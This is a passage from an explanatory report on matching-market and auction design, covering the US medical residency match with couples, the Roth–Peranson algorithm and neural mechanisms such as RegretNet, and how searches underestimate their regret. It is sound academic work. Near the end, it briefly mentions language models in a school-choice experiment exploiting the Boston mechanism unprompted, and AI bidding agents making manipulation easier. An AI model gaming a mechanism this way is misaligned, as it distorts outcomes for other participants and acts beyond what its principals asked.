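New American doctors train in hospitals as residents and get their posts through the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). Applicants interview with hospitals' training programmes, and then each side ranks the other. In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted rankings, according to the American Medical Association's *Largest Match Day on record* (2026). NRMP's *2026 Match by the Number* (2026) reports 1,258 couples, so about 5 per cent of applicants applied with a partner. When couples take part, no algorithm can guarantee a stable matching. Since 1998 the NRMP has used an algorithm that two people designed by hand, and nobody has proved that it will find a stable matching for next year's lists.

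Almost all medical graduates were men when the match began in the early 1950s. By 1978 women made up 21 per cent of graduates, and some graduates were married to each other. *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013) describes how many of these couples started looking for jobs outside the match, because until 1983 the match did not let couples rank pairs of posts. A couple can now, for example, rank two posts in Boston first and two in Los Angeles second, and leave out every pair that would separate them.

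### A market with no stable matching

Kojima and colleagues give an example in which a single doctor $s$ and a couple, $f$ and $m$, apply to hospitals $h_1$ and $h_2$, which have one post each. The couple will accept posts only if $f$ goes to $h_1$ and $m$ goes to $h_2$. Doctor $s$ prefers $h_1$ to $h_2$. Hospital $h_1$ prefers $f$ to $s$, and $h_2$ prefers $s$ to $m$.

With couples, a matching is stable only if it also passes a further test. A couple and two hospitals block it if the couple prefers that pair of posts to what it has, and each hospital has room for the partner in question or would take him or her over somebody it holds. In the example, somebody blocks every possible matching:

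| Matching | Who blocks it |
|---|---|
| $f$–$h_1$, $m$–$h_2$, $s$ unmatched | $s$ and $h_2$ |
| $s$–$h_1$, couple unmatched | the couple, $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
| $s$–$h_2$, couple unmatched | $s$ and $h_1$ |
| nobody matched | $s$ and $h_1$ |

The problem arises because the couple won't accept a job for one partner unless the other has one too. If $f$ were willing to work at $h_1$ while $m$ had no job, matching $f$ with $h_1$ and $s$ with $h_2$ would be stable. More generally, Bettina Klaus and Flip Klijn proved that a stable matching exists if, among the jobs a couple finds acceptable, a better job for one partner is always better for the couple. Real couples rarely have such preferences. Kojima and colleagues examined the lists of 167 couples in the American match for psychology interns, and only one met the condition.

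Other theorems about deferred acceptance (DA) also no longer hold when couples apply together. There may be no stable matching that all applicants like best, and an applicant may have a job in one stable matching but not in another. Applicants can sometimes gain by lying about their preferences, even when they propose.

### What NP-completeness means here

In 1990 Eytan Ronn proved that even deciding whether a stable matching with couples exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Here the evidence is a matching, which a computer can check by looking for blocking pairs and couples. "Complete" means that every other problem in NP can be translated quickly into this one, so a method that always solved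 this problem quickly would do the same for all of them. Nobody knows such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The NRMP therefore has no known way to quickly find a stable matching whenever there is one.

The problem remains NP-complete in some simplified markets. *Solving Hard Stable Matching Problems Involving Groups of Similar Agents* (2017) notes that this is true when every hospital has one post and there are no single doctors. *The Hospitals / Residents Problem with Couples* (2013) proves the same for markets in which all hospitals take their rankings from one common list of doctors, and all doctors take theirs from common lists of hospitals and pairs of hospitals.

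These results concern the worst case, and the lists that doctors actually submit may be much easier to match. But the results mean that when a fast algorithm fails to find a stable matching, its operators may be unable to tell whether none exists or the algorithm missed it. Klaus, Klijn and Massó (2005), in *Some Things Couples Always Wanted to Know about Stable Matchings*, showed that the NRMP's algorithm can miss a stable matching even when couples have preferences of a kind that guarantees one exists.

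### The Roth–Peranson algorithm

In the mid-1990s medical students began to suspect that the match favoured hospitals and that applicants could game it. They had some reason to suspect this, because the old algorithm was mostly a hospital-proposing version of DA, with a later phase to fix the problems that couples caused. In 1995 the NRMP's board commissioned a replacement from Alvin Roth, who had proved that no stable rule is strategyproof for both sides, and Elliott Peranson of National Matching Services. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) describes the new algorithm, which works roughly as follows.

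1. All posts start empty. Single applicants enter one at a time and propose down their lists, as in DA.
2. Couples then enter one at a time and propose down their lists of pairs. A couple can displace two people at once.
3. If a programme drops one partner, the other partner gives up his or her post too, and the couple returns to its list. The algorithm puts the programme that the second partner left on a list for re-examination.
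4. For each programme on that list, the algorithm finds the applicants who might now form a block with it, and they propose again from the top of their lists.
5. When nobody is waiting to propose and no programme needs re-examination, nothing blocks the matching among the people who have entered so far. The next applicant or couple can then enter.

Without couples, steps 3 and 4 are never used and the result is the same as under applicant-proposing DA. Couples make these steps necessary because a partner may withdraw. Ordinary DA is stable because a hospital never has reason to regret a rejection. But if $h_1$ rejects $s$ to take $f$, and $f$ then leaves because $m$ has lost a job elsewhere, $h_1$ has an open position that $s$ could have filled.

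In the example, this produces an endless loop. Doctor $s$ takes $h_1$, and the couple arrives and displaces $s$. Doctor $s$ then moves to $h_2$ and displaces $m$. Then $f$ leaves $h_1$ and $s$ moves back there, which frees $h_2$ for the couple to try again. To detect loops, the algorithm logs who has withdrawn from which post and looks for repeats. It then breaks the loop and continues with the other applicants, which may or may not lead to a stable matching.

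With couples, the order in which people enter can affect the result, and the theory gave the designers no basis for choosing one. They tested several orders on the lists from 1993, 1994 and 1995. The order never changed the results of more than 12 applicants in a year. But in one set of runs on the 1994 lists, mixing couples with single applicants produced 148 loops, while bringing couples in last produced none. The designers therefore put couples last. Choosing the order at random can help an algorithm escape some loops, but they decided against it because they wanted anybody with the lists to be able to reproduce the match exactly.

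### Tests on five years of lists

Roth and Peranson tested the algorithm on the lists from 1987 and from 1993 to 1996, about 111,000 applicants in all. It found a stable matching every time. Replacing the old algorithm with the new one changed the results for only 14 to 21 applicants a year, about one in a thousand. In three of the five years some of them did worse, and in 1987 one was left without a post. Neither could have happened in a market without couples or other links between posts, such as when an applicant needs a first-year post to go with a second-year one.

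They then estimated how many participants could have gained by misreporting. They could not test every possible lie, so they tested one kind, cutting a list short. For example, an applicant who got their third choice would list only the first two. In a market without couples, any applicant who can gain by lying can gain as much by cutting their list short. To see whether this was nearly true of the real match, the designers checked whether anything an applicant listed below the post they received affected the outcome. It did for only four of more than 60,000 applicants.

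Shortening one person's list can also help other people, so the designers narrowed the group down in rounds. They shortened everybody's list, restored the lists of those who did no better, and repeated this until the group stopped shrinking. The table gives the number left in each year, an upper limit on how many could have gained by shortening their own list.

| | Applicants | Could gain, old algorithm | Could gain, new algorithm | Programmes | Could gain, old algorithm | Could gain, new algorithm |
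|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 12 | 0 | 3,170 | 15 | 27 |
| 1993 | 20,916 | 22 | 0 | 3,622 | 12 | 28 |
| 1994 | 22,353 | 13 | 2 | 3,662 | 15 | 27 |
| 1995 | 22,937 | 16 | 2 | 3,745 | 23 | 36 |
| 1996 | 24,749 | 11 | 9 | 3,758 | 14 | 18 |

Under the new algorithm, fewer than 0.04 per cent of applicants and fewer than 1 per cent of programmes could have gained by misreporting their preferences in any of these years. For 1995, closer analysis lowered the estimated number of such programmes from 36 to 22. Fewer than 1 per cent of programmes could have gained by hiding posts. To gain in any of these ways, a participant would have needed to know a great deal about everyone else's lists, and an applicant who cut too many choices from their own list could have ended up without a post.

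These figures were calculated as if the submitted lists were true. If applicants had already taken every chance to lie profitably, their lists would show few chances left. Roth and Peranson answered this objection by simulating markets in which they knew the true preferences. When more than 10,000 applicants had 15 interviews each, fewer than 0.1 per cent got different results depending on which side proposed, much as in the real match. When everybody could interview everywhere, over 90 per cent did, even in a market of only 1,000. The simulations had no couples, so they don't fully answer the objection, but they make it much less plausible. They also suggest that honesty is safe in the match largely because interviews are expensive. If interviewing became cheap enough for applicants to rank hundreds of programmes, the old results might no longer apply.

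*Stability in Large Matching Markets with Complementarities* (Ashlagi, Braverman and Hassidim, 2014) reports that the NRMP had found a stable matching every year since it adopted the algorithm. Peranson told Kojima and colleagues that several dozen annual markets had seen only a few failures in a decade.

### Theorems for large markets

Kojima and colleagues offered an explanation for why the Roth–Peranson algorithm works so well even though it could fail. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the probability that a stable matching exists approaches 1 as the market grows, and so does the probability that the algorithm finds one. Ashlagi and colleagues later allowed many more couples, but their proof uses a different algorithm.

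| | Kojima and colleagues | Ashlagi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Market size $n$ | number of hospitals | number of single doctors |
| Couples | at most about $n^a$, with $a < 1/2$ | at most about $n^{1-\varepsilon}$, for some $\varepsilon > 0$ |
| Posts | may be fewer than doctors | exceed single doctors by a fixed proportion, with a limit on posts per hospital |
| Doctors' lists | no longer than a small multiple of $\log n$ | any length |

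Both papers assume that doctors' preferences are random and independent of each other, that no hospital is more than a fixed number of times as popular as another, and that hospitals find every doctor acceptable. Kojima and colleagues note that hospitals need only find the doctors who list them acceptable, a more realistic assumption because both sides mostly rank only those they met in interviews.

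A rough calculation, which Ashlagi and colleagues set out, shows where the limit of $\sqrt{n}$ comes from. Suppose $m$ couples enter after the single doctors. Each couple may displace somebody, who displaces somebody else, and so on until the chain reaches a vacancy. If a fixed share of posts is vacant, the chain almost never has more than a multiple of $\log n$ links. The couples hold at most $2m$ posts, so the chance that one chain hits any of them is of the order of $m \log n / n$. Adding this up over all $m$ couples gives

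$$\frac{m^2 \log n}{n},$$

which shrinks to zero if $m = n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$. In a large enough market, then, couples almost never displace each other, and there is nothing to start a loop.

In real markets, couples do displace each other. Kojima and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm, which stops as soon as anyone displaces a member of a couple, on nine years of lists from the psychology match. In three of those years it failed with all 1,000 orders of couples they tried, although a fuller version of the procedure found a stable matching in every year. Ashlagi and colleagues explain why a stable matching can still be found when couples displace each other. If one couple displaces another, the algorithm can start again with the displacing couple ahead of the one it displaced. This fails only when there is a circle, in which each couple displaces the next and the last displaces the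 first, and circles remain rare even with many more than $\sqrt{n}$ couples.

They also found that if the number of couples grows in proportion to the market, the probability that no stable matching exists does not shrink to zero. This result should worry the NRMP, because partners applying together rose from about 3.5 per cent of applicants in 1987 to about 5 per cent in 2026, while the number of applicants more than doubled. The probability of failure may still be tiny when 5 per cent of applicants apply as couples, but the theorem does not give a figure. Kojima and colleagues simulated markets of roughly the NRMP's size, with 600 couples, and found a stable matching about 95 per cent of the time, which is a worse record than the real match has.

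The favourable theorems don't give the NRMP a guarantee either, because they describe a sequence of ever larger markets and the NRMP is one market of one size. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that their formal bounds are too loose to be useful for a market of about 2,000 people, so they turned to simulations. Ashlagi and colleagues add that with 16,000 doctors it is hard to tell from data whether couples are a constant share or a very slowly shrinking one. The theorems help explain the match's success, but the main reason to expect a stable matching next year is still that there was one in earlier years.

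### Designed by hand, but not proved

People can write a rule by hand without proving how it behaves, as with the Roth–Peranson algorithm. The evidence that lying about preferences rarely helps under this algorithm comes from trying lies on a sample of preference lists. Researchers test neural networks the same way, and the evidence has the same weaknesses.

The NRMP can check that each year's matching is stable before announcing it. The check doesn't depend on how the matching was produced, so it would work equally well on a matching from a neural network. With the hand-written procedure, the designers could also explain what went wrong. They could trace every loop to a partner's withdrawal or a similar link between posts, so they knew which experiments to run and what the program should log. Outsiders could not follow the procedure completely, however, because the exact rule for breaking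 a loop was not public when Kojima and colleagues wrote in 2013.

The difference between evidence and proof also affects what organisers can tell applicants. A school district that uses DA without a limit on list length can promise families that lying never helps. The NRMP also told applicants to rank programmes honestly, but it could say only that they were "highly unlikely" to gain from a false list.

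## Neural networks trained to leave little to gain from lying

Roth and Peranson designed the doctors' match to find stable matchings, and found in tests that participants rarely gain by lying. A designer can also train a neural network to leave little to gain from lying, and choose how much stability to give up for this. Ravindranath and colleagues started this work for two-sided matching in a 2021 paper, which they revised in 2023. Researchers had begun training auctions the same way a few years earlier, and some of them believed that bidders could gain almost nothing by lying when they could gain a lot.

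### From rankings to a table of chances

A network takes numbers as input, so Ravindranath and colleagues turn each ranking into equally spaced scores. With three firms, all acceptable, a worker's first choice scores 1, the second 2/3 and the third 1/3. Staying unmatched scores 0, and unacceptable firms get negative scores. The equal spacing only encodes the order, and the definition of regret does not require anyone's preferences to be evenly spaced.

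The network turns these scores into two tables of positive numbers. It rescales the first so that each worker's chances add up to 1, including the chance of staying unmatched, and rescales the second in the same way for each firm. The smaller of the two numbers in each cell becomes the chance that the worker and firm are matched. No one's total chance of being matched can then exceed 1, and by a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, some lottery over ordinary matchings produces exactly these chances. The network also enters a zero wherever a worker or firm has declared the other unacceptable. This construction doesn't guarantee stability or strategyproofness, so the loss function has to encourage them during training.

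The stability violation measures how strongly each worker and firm would want to leave their matches for each other. Write $r_{wf}$ for the chance that the network matches $w$ with $f$, $p_{wf}$ for the score that $w$ gives $f$, and $q_{wf}$ for the score that $f$ gives $w$. Then

$$\mathrm{stv}_{wf} = \Big(\sum_{w'} r_{w'f}\max\{q_{wf}-q_{w'f},\,0\}\Big)\Big(\sum_{f'} r_{wf'}\max\{p_{wf}-p_{wf'},\,0\}\Big),$$

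where the sums include staying unmatched. The first factor is how much $f$ would gain on average by swapping its lottery for $w$ whenever $w$ is better, and the second is the same for $w$. The formula multiplies them because a pair blocks only if both want to move.

In the three-by-three market from the start of the report, $w_2$ and $f_2$ rank each other first. The variant of random serial dictatorship (RSD) in which both workers and firms take turns matches them with probability 3/4. Otherwise, $w_2$ gets $f_1$ (probability 1/6) or $f_3$ (1/12), and $f_2$ gets $w_1$, its last choice (1/4). The worker's factor is 1/6 × 1/3 + 1/12 × 2/3 = 1/9, and the firm's is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. The violation is their product, 1/54 (about 0.019). Under deferred acceptance (DA), the violation is zero.

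Regret uses the strict definition of honesty for lotteries, whose technical name is first-order stochastic dominance. A worker's regret is the most that any lie can raise their chance of getting one of their top $k$ choices, for any $k$ down to the last acceptable firm:

$$\mathrm{regret}_w = \max_{\text{lies}}\;\max_{k}\;\big[\Pr(\text{top } k \text{ after the lie}) - \Pr(\text{top } k \text{ after the truth})\big].$$

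A firm's regret is defined the same way. When $f_1$ removed $w_3$ from its list under worker-proposing DA, its chance of getting its first choice rose from 0 to 1, so its regret there is 1, the highest possible.

Ravindranath and colleagues prove that this number is also the most expected utility a participant could gain by lying, for any utilities between 0 and 1 that fit the ranking. Let $\delta_k$ be the drop in utility from the $k$th choice to the next, with the last acceptable choice dropping to zero. The gain from a lie is then $\sum_k \delta_k \times$ (the rise in the chance of a top-$k$ match). The drops add up to at most 1, so the gain is largest when the whole drop comes at the $k$ with the biggest rise, which means the participant wants one of their top $k$ choices and doesn't care which.

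In each training step, the computer tries every possible lie for each participant and keeps the most profitable one. It then adjusts the network's parameters to make those lies less profitable and the matches more stable. The $\lambda$ in the loss function sets the balance between these two goals. The adjustment may make a different lie the most profitable, so the computer has to search again in the next step.

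### Better than a weighted coin

Ravindranath and colleagues trained networks with many values of $\lambda$, all for markets of four workers and four firms. In one kind of market, everybody's ranking was random, and each participant had a 20 per cent chance of cutting their list short. In three other kinds, each participant instead had a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of adopting a ranking common to their side. Training took 4.6 hours per market on one graphics processor.

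A designer can trade stability against honesty without training a network, by tossing a weighted coin to choose between DA and RSD. The 2023 revision compares the networks with these mixtures and adds top trading cycles (TTC) to the rules being mixed, but it does not add larger markets.

On the 204,800 test profiles, the networks trained with $\lambda = 0$ had almost no regret and were about as unstable as RSD. Those trained with $\lambda$ close to 1 came close to DA. At values in between, the networks did better than any mixture of the three rules. When rankings were random or only slightly correlated, some networks had much less regret than DA and were only slightly less stable. When rankings were strongly correlated, some were much more stable than RSD and had only slightly more regret. If everybody reported honestly, networks with $\lambda$ of 0.8 or more also gave participants good matches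 on average.

These results are good evidence that the mixtures can be improved on. Ravindranath and colleagues go further and call some networks "provably" almost as stable as DA, but they measured stability only as an average over simulated profiles. They looked for a suitable public dataset and found none. They present the networks mainly as a target for economic theory, since if a network can strike this balance, perhaps someone can write down a rule that does so and prove it.

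The search for lies keeps the markets small. A worker can rank four firms and the option of staying unmatched in 120 different orders. With ten firms there are almost 40 million orders, and the computer would have to try them for every participant at every profile. Ravindranath and colleagues suggest letting people list only their top few choices. This helps if the limit is very low, since there are only 720 ways to list three firms out of ten. It would not help with New York's limit of 12 schools, because even a family that has settled on its 12 can order them in 479 million ways. Another suggestion is to treat rankings as points in a continuous space and find good lies by moving through it in small steps, which is how researchers train auctions.

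### RegretNet

Roger Myerson worked out in 1981 how a seller should auction a single item to earn the most while keeping bidders honest. The problem is much harder with several items, and by 2017 nobody had found the best strategyproof auction even for two bidders and two items. In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) tried training a network to find such auctions.

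Their network, RegretNet, has one part that computes each bidder's chance of winning each item and another that computes the payments. Its structure ensures that it never gives away the same item twice and never charges honest bidders more than their expected winnings are worth to them. It does not ensure that bidders do best by being honest. For a bidder $i$ with true values $v_i$, when the others bid $v_{-i}$, regret is

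$$\mathrm{rgt}_i(v) = \max_{b}\,\big[u_i(b, v_{-i}) - u_i(v_i, v_{-i})\big],$$

where $u_i$ is the value of what $i$ wins minus what $i$ pays, and $b$ is any bid. Training minimises

$$-\,\text{revenue} + \sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathrm{rgt}_i + \frac{\rho}{2}\Big(\sum_i \mathrm{rgt}_i\Big)^2,$$

with regret averaged over a batch of simulated auctions. The computer raises the penalty $\alpha_i$ every so often, by more if bidder $i$ still has a lot of regret, so the network concentrates on revenue at first and on regret later. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022), which introduced a successor called RegretFormer, notes that the starting penalties and the speed at which they grow control how the network trades revenue against regret.

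The computer searches for profitable lies by gradient ascent, because bids are continuous and it cannot list every lie. It starts from a false bid, calculates how a tiny change in each number would affect the bidder's profit, moves the bid slightly in the direction that increases profit fastest, and repeats. Dütting and colleagues took 25 such steps per update in training. For the final test, they ran 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and kept the most profitable lie.

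RegretNet came close to the optimum wherever the optimum was known. For one bidder and two items, each worth between 0 and 1, the best strategyproof auction earns 0.550 on average, and RegretNet earned 0.554 with measured regret below 0.001. It could beat the optimum only because it is not quite strategyproof. With two bidders and two items, it earned 0.878, while the best auction from two earlier families of strategyproof auctions earned 0.862. It also handled auctions with five bidders and ten items, far beyond what theory could solve.

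Dütting and colleagues proved a theorem about how well regret in training predicts regret in use. If they train on $L$ simulated auctions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{expected regret} \;\le\; \text{average regret in training} + 2\Delta_L + C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{L}},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\Delta_L$ depends on the size of the network and shrinks towards zero as $L$ grows. This deals with the danger that the training auctions were unusually easy. But it covers only new auctions drawn from the same distribution, and the regret on the right-hand side is the true maximum over all lies. In practice nobody has that number, only the best lie that gradient ascent happened to find.

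### A search can only give a lower bound

Regret is the maximum gain from lying, so if a search finds a lie that gains 0.1, regret is at least 0.1. If the search finds nothing, regret could still be any size, because the search may have stopped at a local maximum or taken steps too short to reach the highest point. Measured regret can therefore be too low but never too high, apart from rounding. This holds for any mechanism, so even a rule written as ordinary code can have zero measured regret and still be open to manipulation.

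Training may make the problem worse. It can lower a network's measured regret by removing profitable lies or by making them hard for gradient ascent to find, and the loss function does not distinguish between the two. Curry and colleagues noted the similarity with image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes to a picture. Researchers studying those classifiers had learned that simple gradient searches often miss the most damaging change, and that the result depends heavily on the search method.

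*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for the auction networks RegretNet, ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet. ALGnet is trained through a game between an auctioneer and a liar. RegretFormer relates bidders and items using attention, the technique language models use to relate words to each other, and lets the designer set a budget for regret. CITransNet also takes in background information about bidders and items. The networks' creators had chosen very different settings for the final search. RegretFormer's creators used one starting point, while RegretNet's used 1,000.

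You and colleagues measured the regret of each of three networks trained for auctions with three bidders and ten items, using all three sets of search settings. Each item was worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder.

| Network | RegretNet's search (1,000 starts, 2,000 steps of size 0.1) | ALGnet's search (300 starts, 300 steps of size 0.001) | RegretFormer's search (1 start, 1,000 steps of size 0.1) |
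|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00040 | 0.00155 |
| ALGnet | 0.00478 | 0.00156 | 0.00389 |
| RegretFormer | 0.01059 | 0.14402 | 0.00517 |

RegretFormer's measured regret rose from 0.00517 to 0.14402, a factor of 28, although the network had not changed. No single search was best for every network. The search with ALGnet's settings found the least regret in RegretNet and ALGnet, but by far the most in RegretFormer. Copying the settings that worked for an earlier network is therefore not enough, even if those settings were demanding.

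Searching for longer also made a large difference. For ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, 100 steps from each of 300 starting points took 3 hours and found regret of 0.00015. Increasing the number of steps to 1,000 took 31 hours and found 0.00510. The largest search, with 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps, took 217 hours and found 0.00524, about 35 times the first figure. Most of the increase came from taking more steps, presumably because a hundred steps of 0.001 don't get far. The last few runs found nearly the same regret, which is encouraging, but a search can also level off because it keeps missing the same profitable lies.

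### Lying about one item at a time

You and colleagues then developed a faster search. Suppose a bidder can choose among 1,000 possible bids for each of ten items. There are $1{,}000^{10} = 10^{30}$ combinations, too many to try. But if the bidder lies about only one item, there are only 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 lies to try.

The best of these gives a lower bound on regret without gradient ascent. For ALGnet with three bidders and ten items, the bound was 0.00217, while the original search had found only 0.00156, so that search had missed lies that change a single number. Adding up the best gains for the separate items gives a rough estimate of the total, but You et al. point out that it is not an upper bound, because lies about several items may work much better together than separately.

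To capture such combinations, they used the one-item lies as starting points for gradient ascent. One starting point combined the best lies for all the items, and each of the others used the best lie for one item alone. Ten items therefore gave 11 starting points, which was enough for RegretNet and ALGnet. For RegretFormer, they added 240 random ones. On ALGnet with five bidders and ten items, this guided search found regret of 0.00525 in 1.2 hours, slightly more regret than the other search had found in 217 hours. In auctions with only two items, they could also check the result by trying every combination of bids, and the two methods agreed to within 0.00001.

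| Network | Bidders × items | Regret, original search | Regret, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 3 × 10 | 0.00162 | 0.00162 |
| RegretNet | 5 × 10 | 0.00472 | 0.00525 |
| ALGnet | 3 × 10 | 0.00156 | 0.00473 |
| ALGnet | 5 × 10 | 0.00248 | 0.00519 |
| RegretFormer | 2 × 2 | 0.00059 | 0.02165 |
| RegretFormer | 2 × 5 | 0.00154 | 0.04255 |
| RegretFormer | 3 × 10 | 0.00517 | 0.36580 |

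CITransNet's regret rose from 0.00024 to 0.00482 in an auction of the same size with a different distribution of values. RegretNet, the oldest of the four, did best, probably because its creators had originally searched hardest for profitable lies. RegretFormer's regret is large enough to undo its main selling point, higher revenue. With three bidders and ten items it appeared to earn 6.18, against 5.54 for RegretNet, but that assumes honest bids. The highest of three random values between 0 and 1 averages 3/4, so ten items are worth at most 7.5 on average to the winners. If the bidders pay 6.18, they keep at most 1.32 between them, or 0.44 each. If the measured regret is an average per bidder, lying would raise a bidder's profit by more than 80 per cent. Few bidders would stay honest, and the auction's revenue under dishonest bids is unknown.

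Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that violations of strategyproofness inflate the original RegretNet's revenue. They forced a version of the network to be exactly strategyproof in single-item auctions with correlated bids. With two bidders, it earned 2.7 per cent less than an upper limit on revenue. A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or a minimum price, earned 4.2 per cent less than the limit. With five bidders, the second-price auction did better, earning 2.4 per cent less than the limit, compared with 2.8 per cent less for the network. The network's size may also have reduced its revenue, since their method of enforcing strategyproofness works only with very small networks.

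### Bounds from above

Showing that regret is low requires an upper bound on it. Curry and colleagues compute one with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit in their network either passes its input on or outputs zero, which a 0-or-1 variable can represent. Once these variables are all fixed, the rest is simple algebra. The solver groups the possible bids by which units are on and computes a ceiling on how much a bidder could gain from any lie in each group. It can skip any group whose ceiling is below the gain from a lie it has already found. When no groups remain, the bidder cannot gain more from any lie than from the best one found.

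The method required changes to RegretNet. Curry and colleagues built the network from piecewise-linear functions. In the versions that were fastest to check, they also gave up the guarantee that honest bidders never pay more than their winnings are worth. With two items, the networks broke this rule in about 5 per cent of cases, by tiny amounts.

The largest auction they certified had three bidders and three items. The solver needed 72 seconds on average to find one bidder's best lie at one set of values, and average regret was 0.024. Two bidders and three items took 161 seconds, while three bidders and two items took 5. Extra items add more time than extra bidders because only one bidder lies at a time, and each item adds another number to lie about. Training the units to stay on or off for as many bids as possible cut the time for one bidder and two items from 26 seconds to 7. These auctions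 are still much smaller than the ten-item auctions that You and colleagues tested, and each certificate covers only one set of values.

Guo and colleagues have since removed that last limitation, but only for auctions of a single item, where the solver only has to check that raising a winning bid never makes it lose. They used networks with two layers of 20 units, for two to five bidders and 65 distributions of bids. With two bidders, the first attempt at training almost always produced a network that passed the check. With three to five, at least six attempts in ten did. Only two distributions, which they had designed to be difficult, needed the extra training and the repair step. The certified auctions earned 0.26 per cent less than the upper limit with two bidders and 0.87 per cent less with five, so requiring a proof sacrificed almost no revenue in this setting. They also extended the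 method to auctions of several identical items in which each bidder wants only one.

With a certificate that covers all bids, bidding honestly also remains the best strategy under distribution shift. If next year's bidders have different values, the auction may earn less, but they still can't gain by lying. When an auction sells several different items, the condition for strategyproofness is much more complicated than "raising a winning bid never makes it lose". An and Du (2026) still count certification among the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review of learned mechanisms. They also warn that training against a stronger search may only teach a network to resist that particular search.

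Small matching markets are easier to certify because rankings are discrete. If four workers and four firms must each rank everybody on the other side, any profile produced by a lie is also the honest profile in some other case, so running the network once on each of the 110 billion profiles would give its worst regret exactly. Ravindranath and colleagues did not do this, but modern computers could. With five on each side there are about 600 billion billion profiles, which is too many to check.

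### Is a small gain worth the trouble?

Supporters of approximate strategyproofness argue that people will not bother to lie for a tiny gain. Someone who expects to gain 0.005 from a lie does best to report honestly if finding that lie would take effort worth more than 0.005 to them. The American doctors' match relies on a similar argument when it tells applicants that they are very unlikely to gain from submitting a false preference list.

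There is a further point in favour of this view. Regret measures what a liar could gain if he or she knew everybody else's bids. Real bidders usually don't, and have to choose one lie $b$ that works well on average against the bids they expect. Since

$$\max_b \mathbb{E}\,[\text{gain from } b] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[\max_b \text{gain from } b\big],$$

they can expect to gain no more than the average regret, and often much less. A seller can also keep the network secret, so that bidders have no copy on which to test their lies. But then bidders must take the seller's word that honesty pays.

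The argument depends on profitable lies being hard to find, and the guided search by You and colleagues finds them quickly. The 217-hour search averaged about 78 seconds for each of their 10,000 test auctions, while the guided search takes less than half a second. A bidder with a copy of the network and a good guess at the other bids could run it before every auction. In online advertising, where the same companies bid repeatedly, even a gain of a fraction of a per cent would soon pay for the software. One firm could also write the software and sell it to everybody else. AI agents that bid on people's behalf would make lying easier still, much as the language models in the school-choice experiment exploited the Boston mechanism without being told how.

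Average regret also becomes less informative once bidders start to lie. Training and testing use honest bids drawn from a known distribution. Liars choose their bids for profit, so the bids the network receives may cluster where it performs worst. The other bidders then face situations that were rare in testing, and their regret may be much higher than the average measured there.

The gains from lying would not be spread evenly either. If only a few large bidders can afford to search for profitable lies, a network with low average regret could be unfair in the same way as the Boston mechanism, though on a smaller scale.

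How much regret to accept should therefore depend on the alternatives. In two-sided matching, no stable mechanism is strategyproof for everybody, so a network with a little regret should be compared with deferred acceptance (DA), under which a firm can sometimes get its first choice instead of its last by lying. Sellers already have strategyproof options. The second-price auction has no regret when there is one item, and separate second-price auctions for several items keep bidders honest if the value of each item doesn't depend on the others. A learned auction gives the seller extra revenue, but bidders who lack good software carry most of the risk that its regret is higher than the tests found. For some problems, a designer can avoid accepting any regret by using a network whose structure makes lying useless.

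## Neural networks that are strategyproof by construction

Most of these networks work with menus. Your menu is everything you could get by submitting some report while everyone else's stay the same. Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that a mechanism is strategyproof if and only if it always gives each participant their favourite item on their menu. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) gives a short proof. If you got anything less than your favourite, you could do better by lying, using the report that gets your favourite. If you always get your favourite, no lie can help, because your report doesn't change your menu.

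They also found a direct way to compute a child's menu under deferred acceptance (DA). The child is removed, and DA is run on the others with the schools proposing. The menu is then every school that has an empty seat or ranks the child above someone it holds. In the school-choice example, without child $p$, school X gets $r$, Y gets $q$, and Z gets nobody. X ranks $p$ above $r$, but Y ranks $q$ above $p$, so $p$'s menu is X and Z. DA gives $p$ whichever of the two $p$ lists higher. Under EADA, the repaired version of DA, $p$'s menu also includes Y, but an honest report of Y, Z, X gets $p$ only Z.

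Hammond's theorem holds however the menu is computed, so a neural network can compute each person's menu, provided that person's own report is not among its inputs. Every strategyproof mechanism gives people the best item on a menu, so building a network around menus doesn't in principle exclude any such mechanism. The hard part is making the menus compatible, because several people may choose the same seat.

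### MenuNet

Sun and Yokoo designed MenuNet for school systems in which each school has a target number of students and the system as a whole can exceed these targets by up to $k$ students. This flexibility can make a stable matching impossible. Suppose two schools have room for only one student between them. Student 1 prefers school 2 and student 2 prefers school 1, but school 1 gives priority to student 1 and school 2 to student 2. If student 1 goes to school 1, the matching is wasteful, because student 1 prefers school 2 and moving there would require no extra seat. If student 1 goes to school 2, the matching is unfair, because student 2 has higher priority there but has no place. The same problems arise if student 2 gets the place. Sun and Yokoo therefore train the network to keep both unfairness and waste low and to spread them evenly.

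From the schools' priorities and targets and the other students' preferences, the network works out a chance $p_c$ that each school $c$ will be open to student $s$, who gets the first open school on his or her list. If the list is $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the chance of ending up at the $j$th school is

$$P_{c_j} = p_{c_j}\prod_{k<j}(1-p_{c_k}).$$

In the earlier example, the student's favourite school, A, was open with probability 0.5 and the second choice, B, with probability 0.8. Suppose A is worth 1.0 to the student and B is worth 0.6. The honest list then has an expected value of 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.74, and the reverse order has one of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.58.

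The proof compares any two neighbours on a list in this way. Let $v_A$ and $v_B$ be what the two schools are worth to the student, and let $\alpha$ be the chance that no school higher on the list is open. Putting A ahead of B rather than behind it changes the student's expected value by

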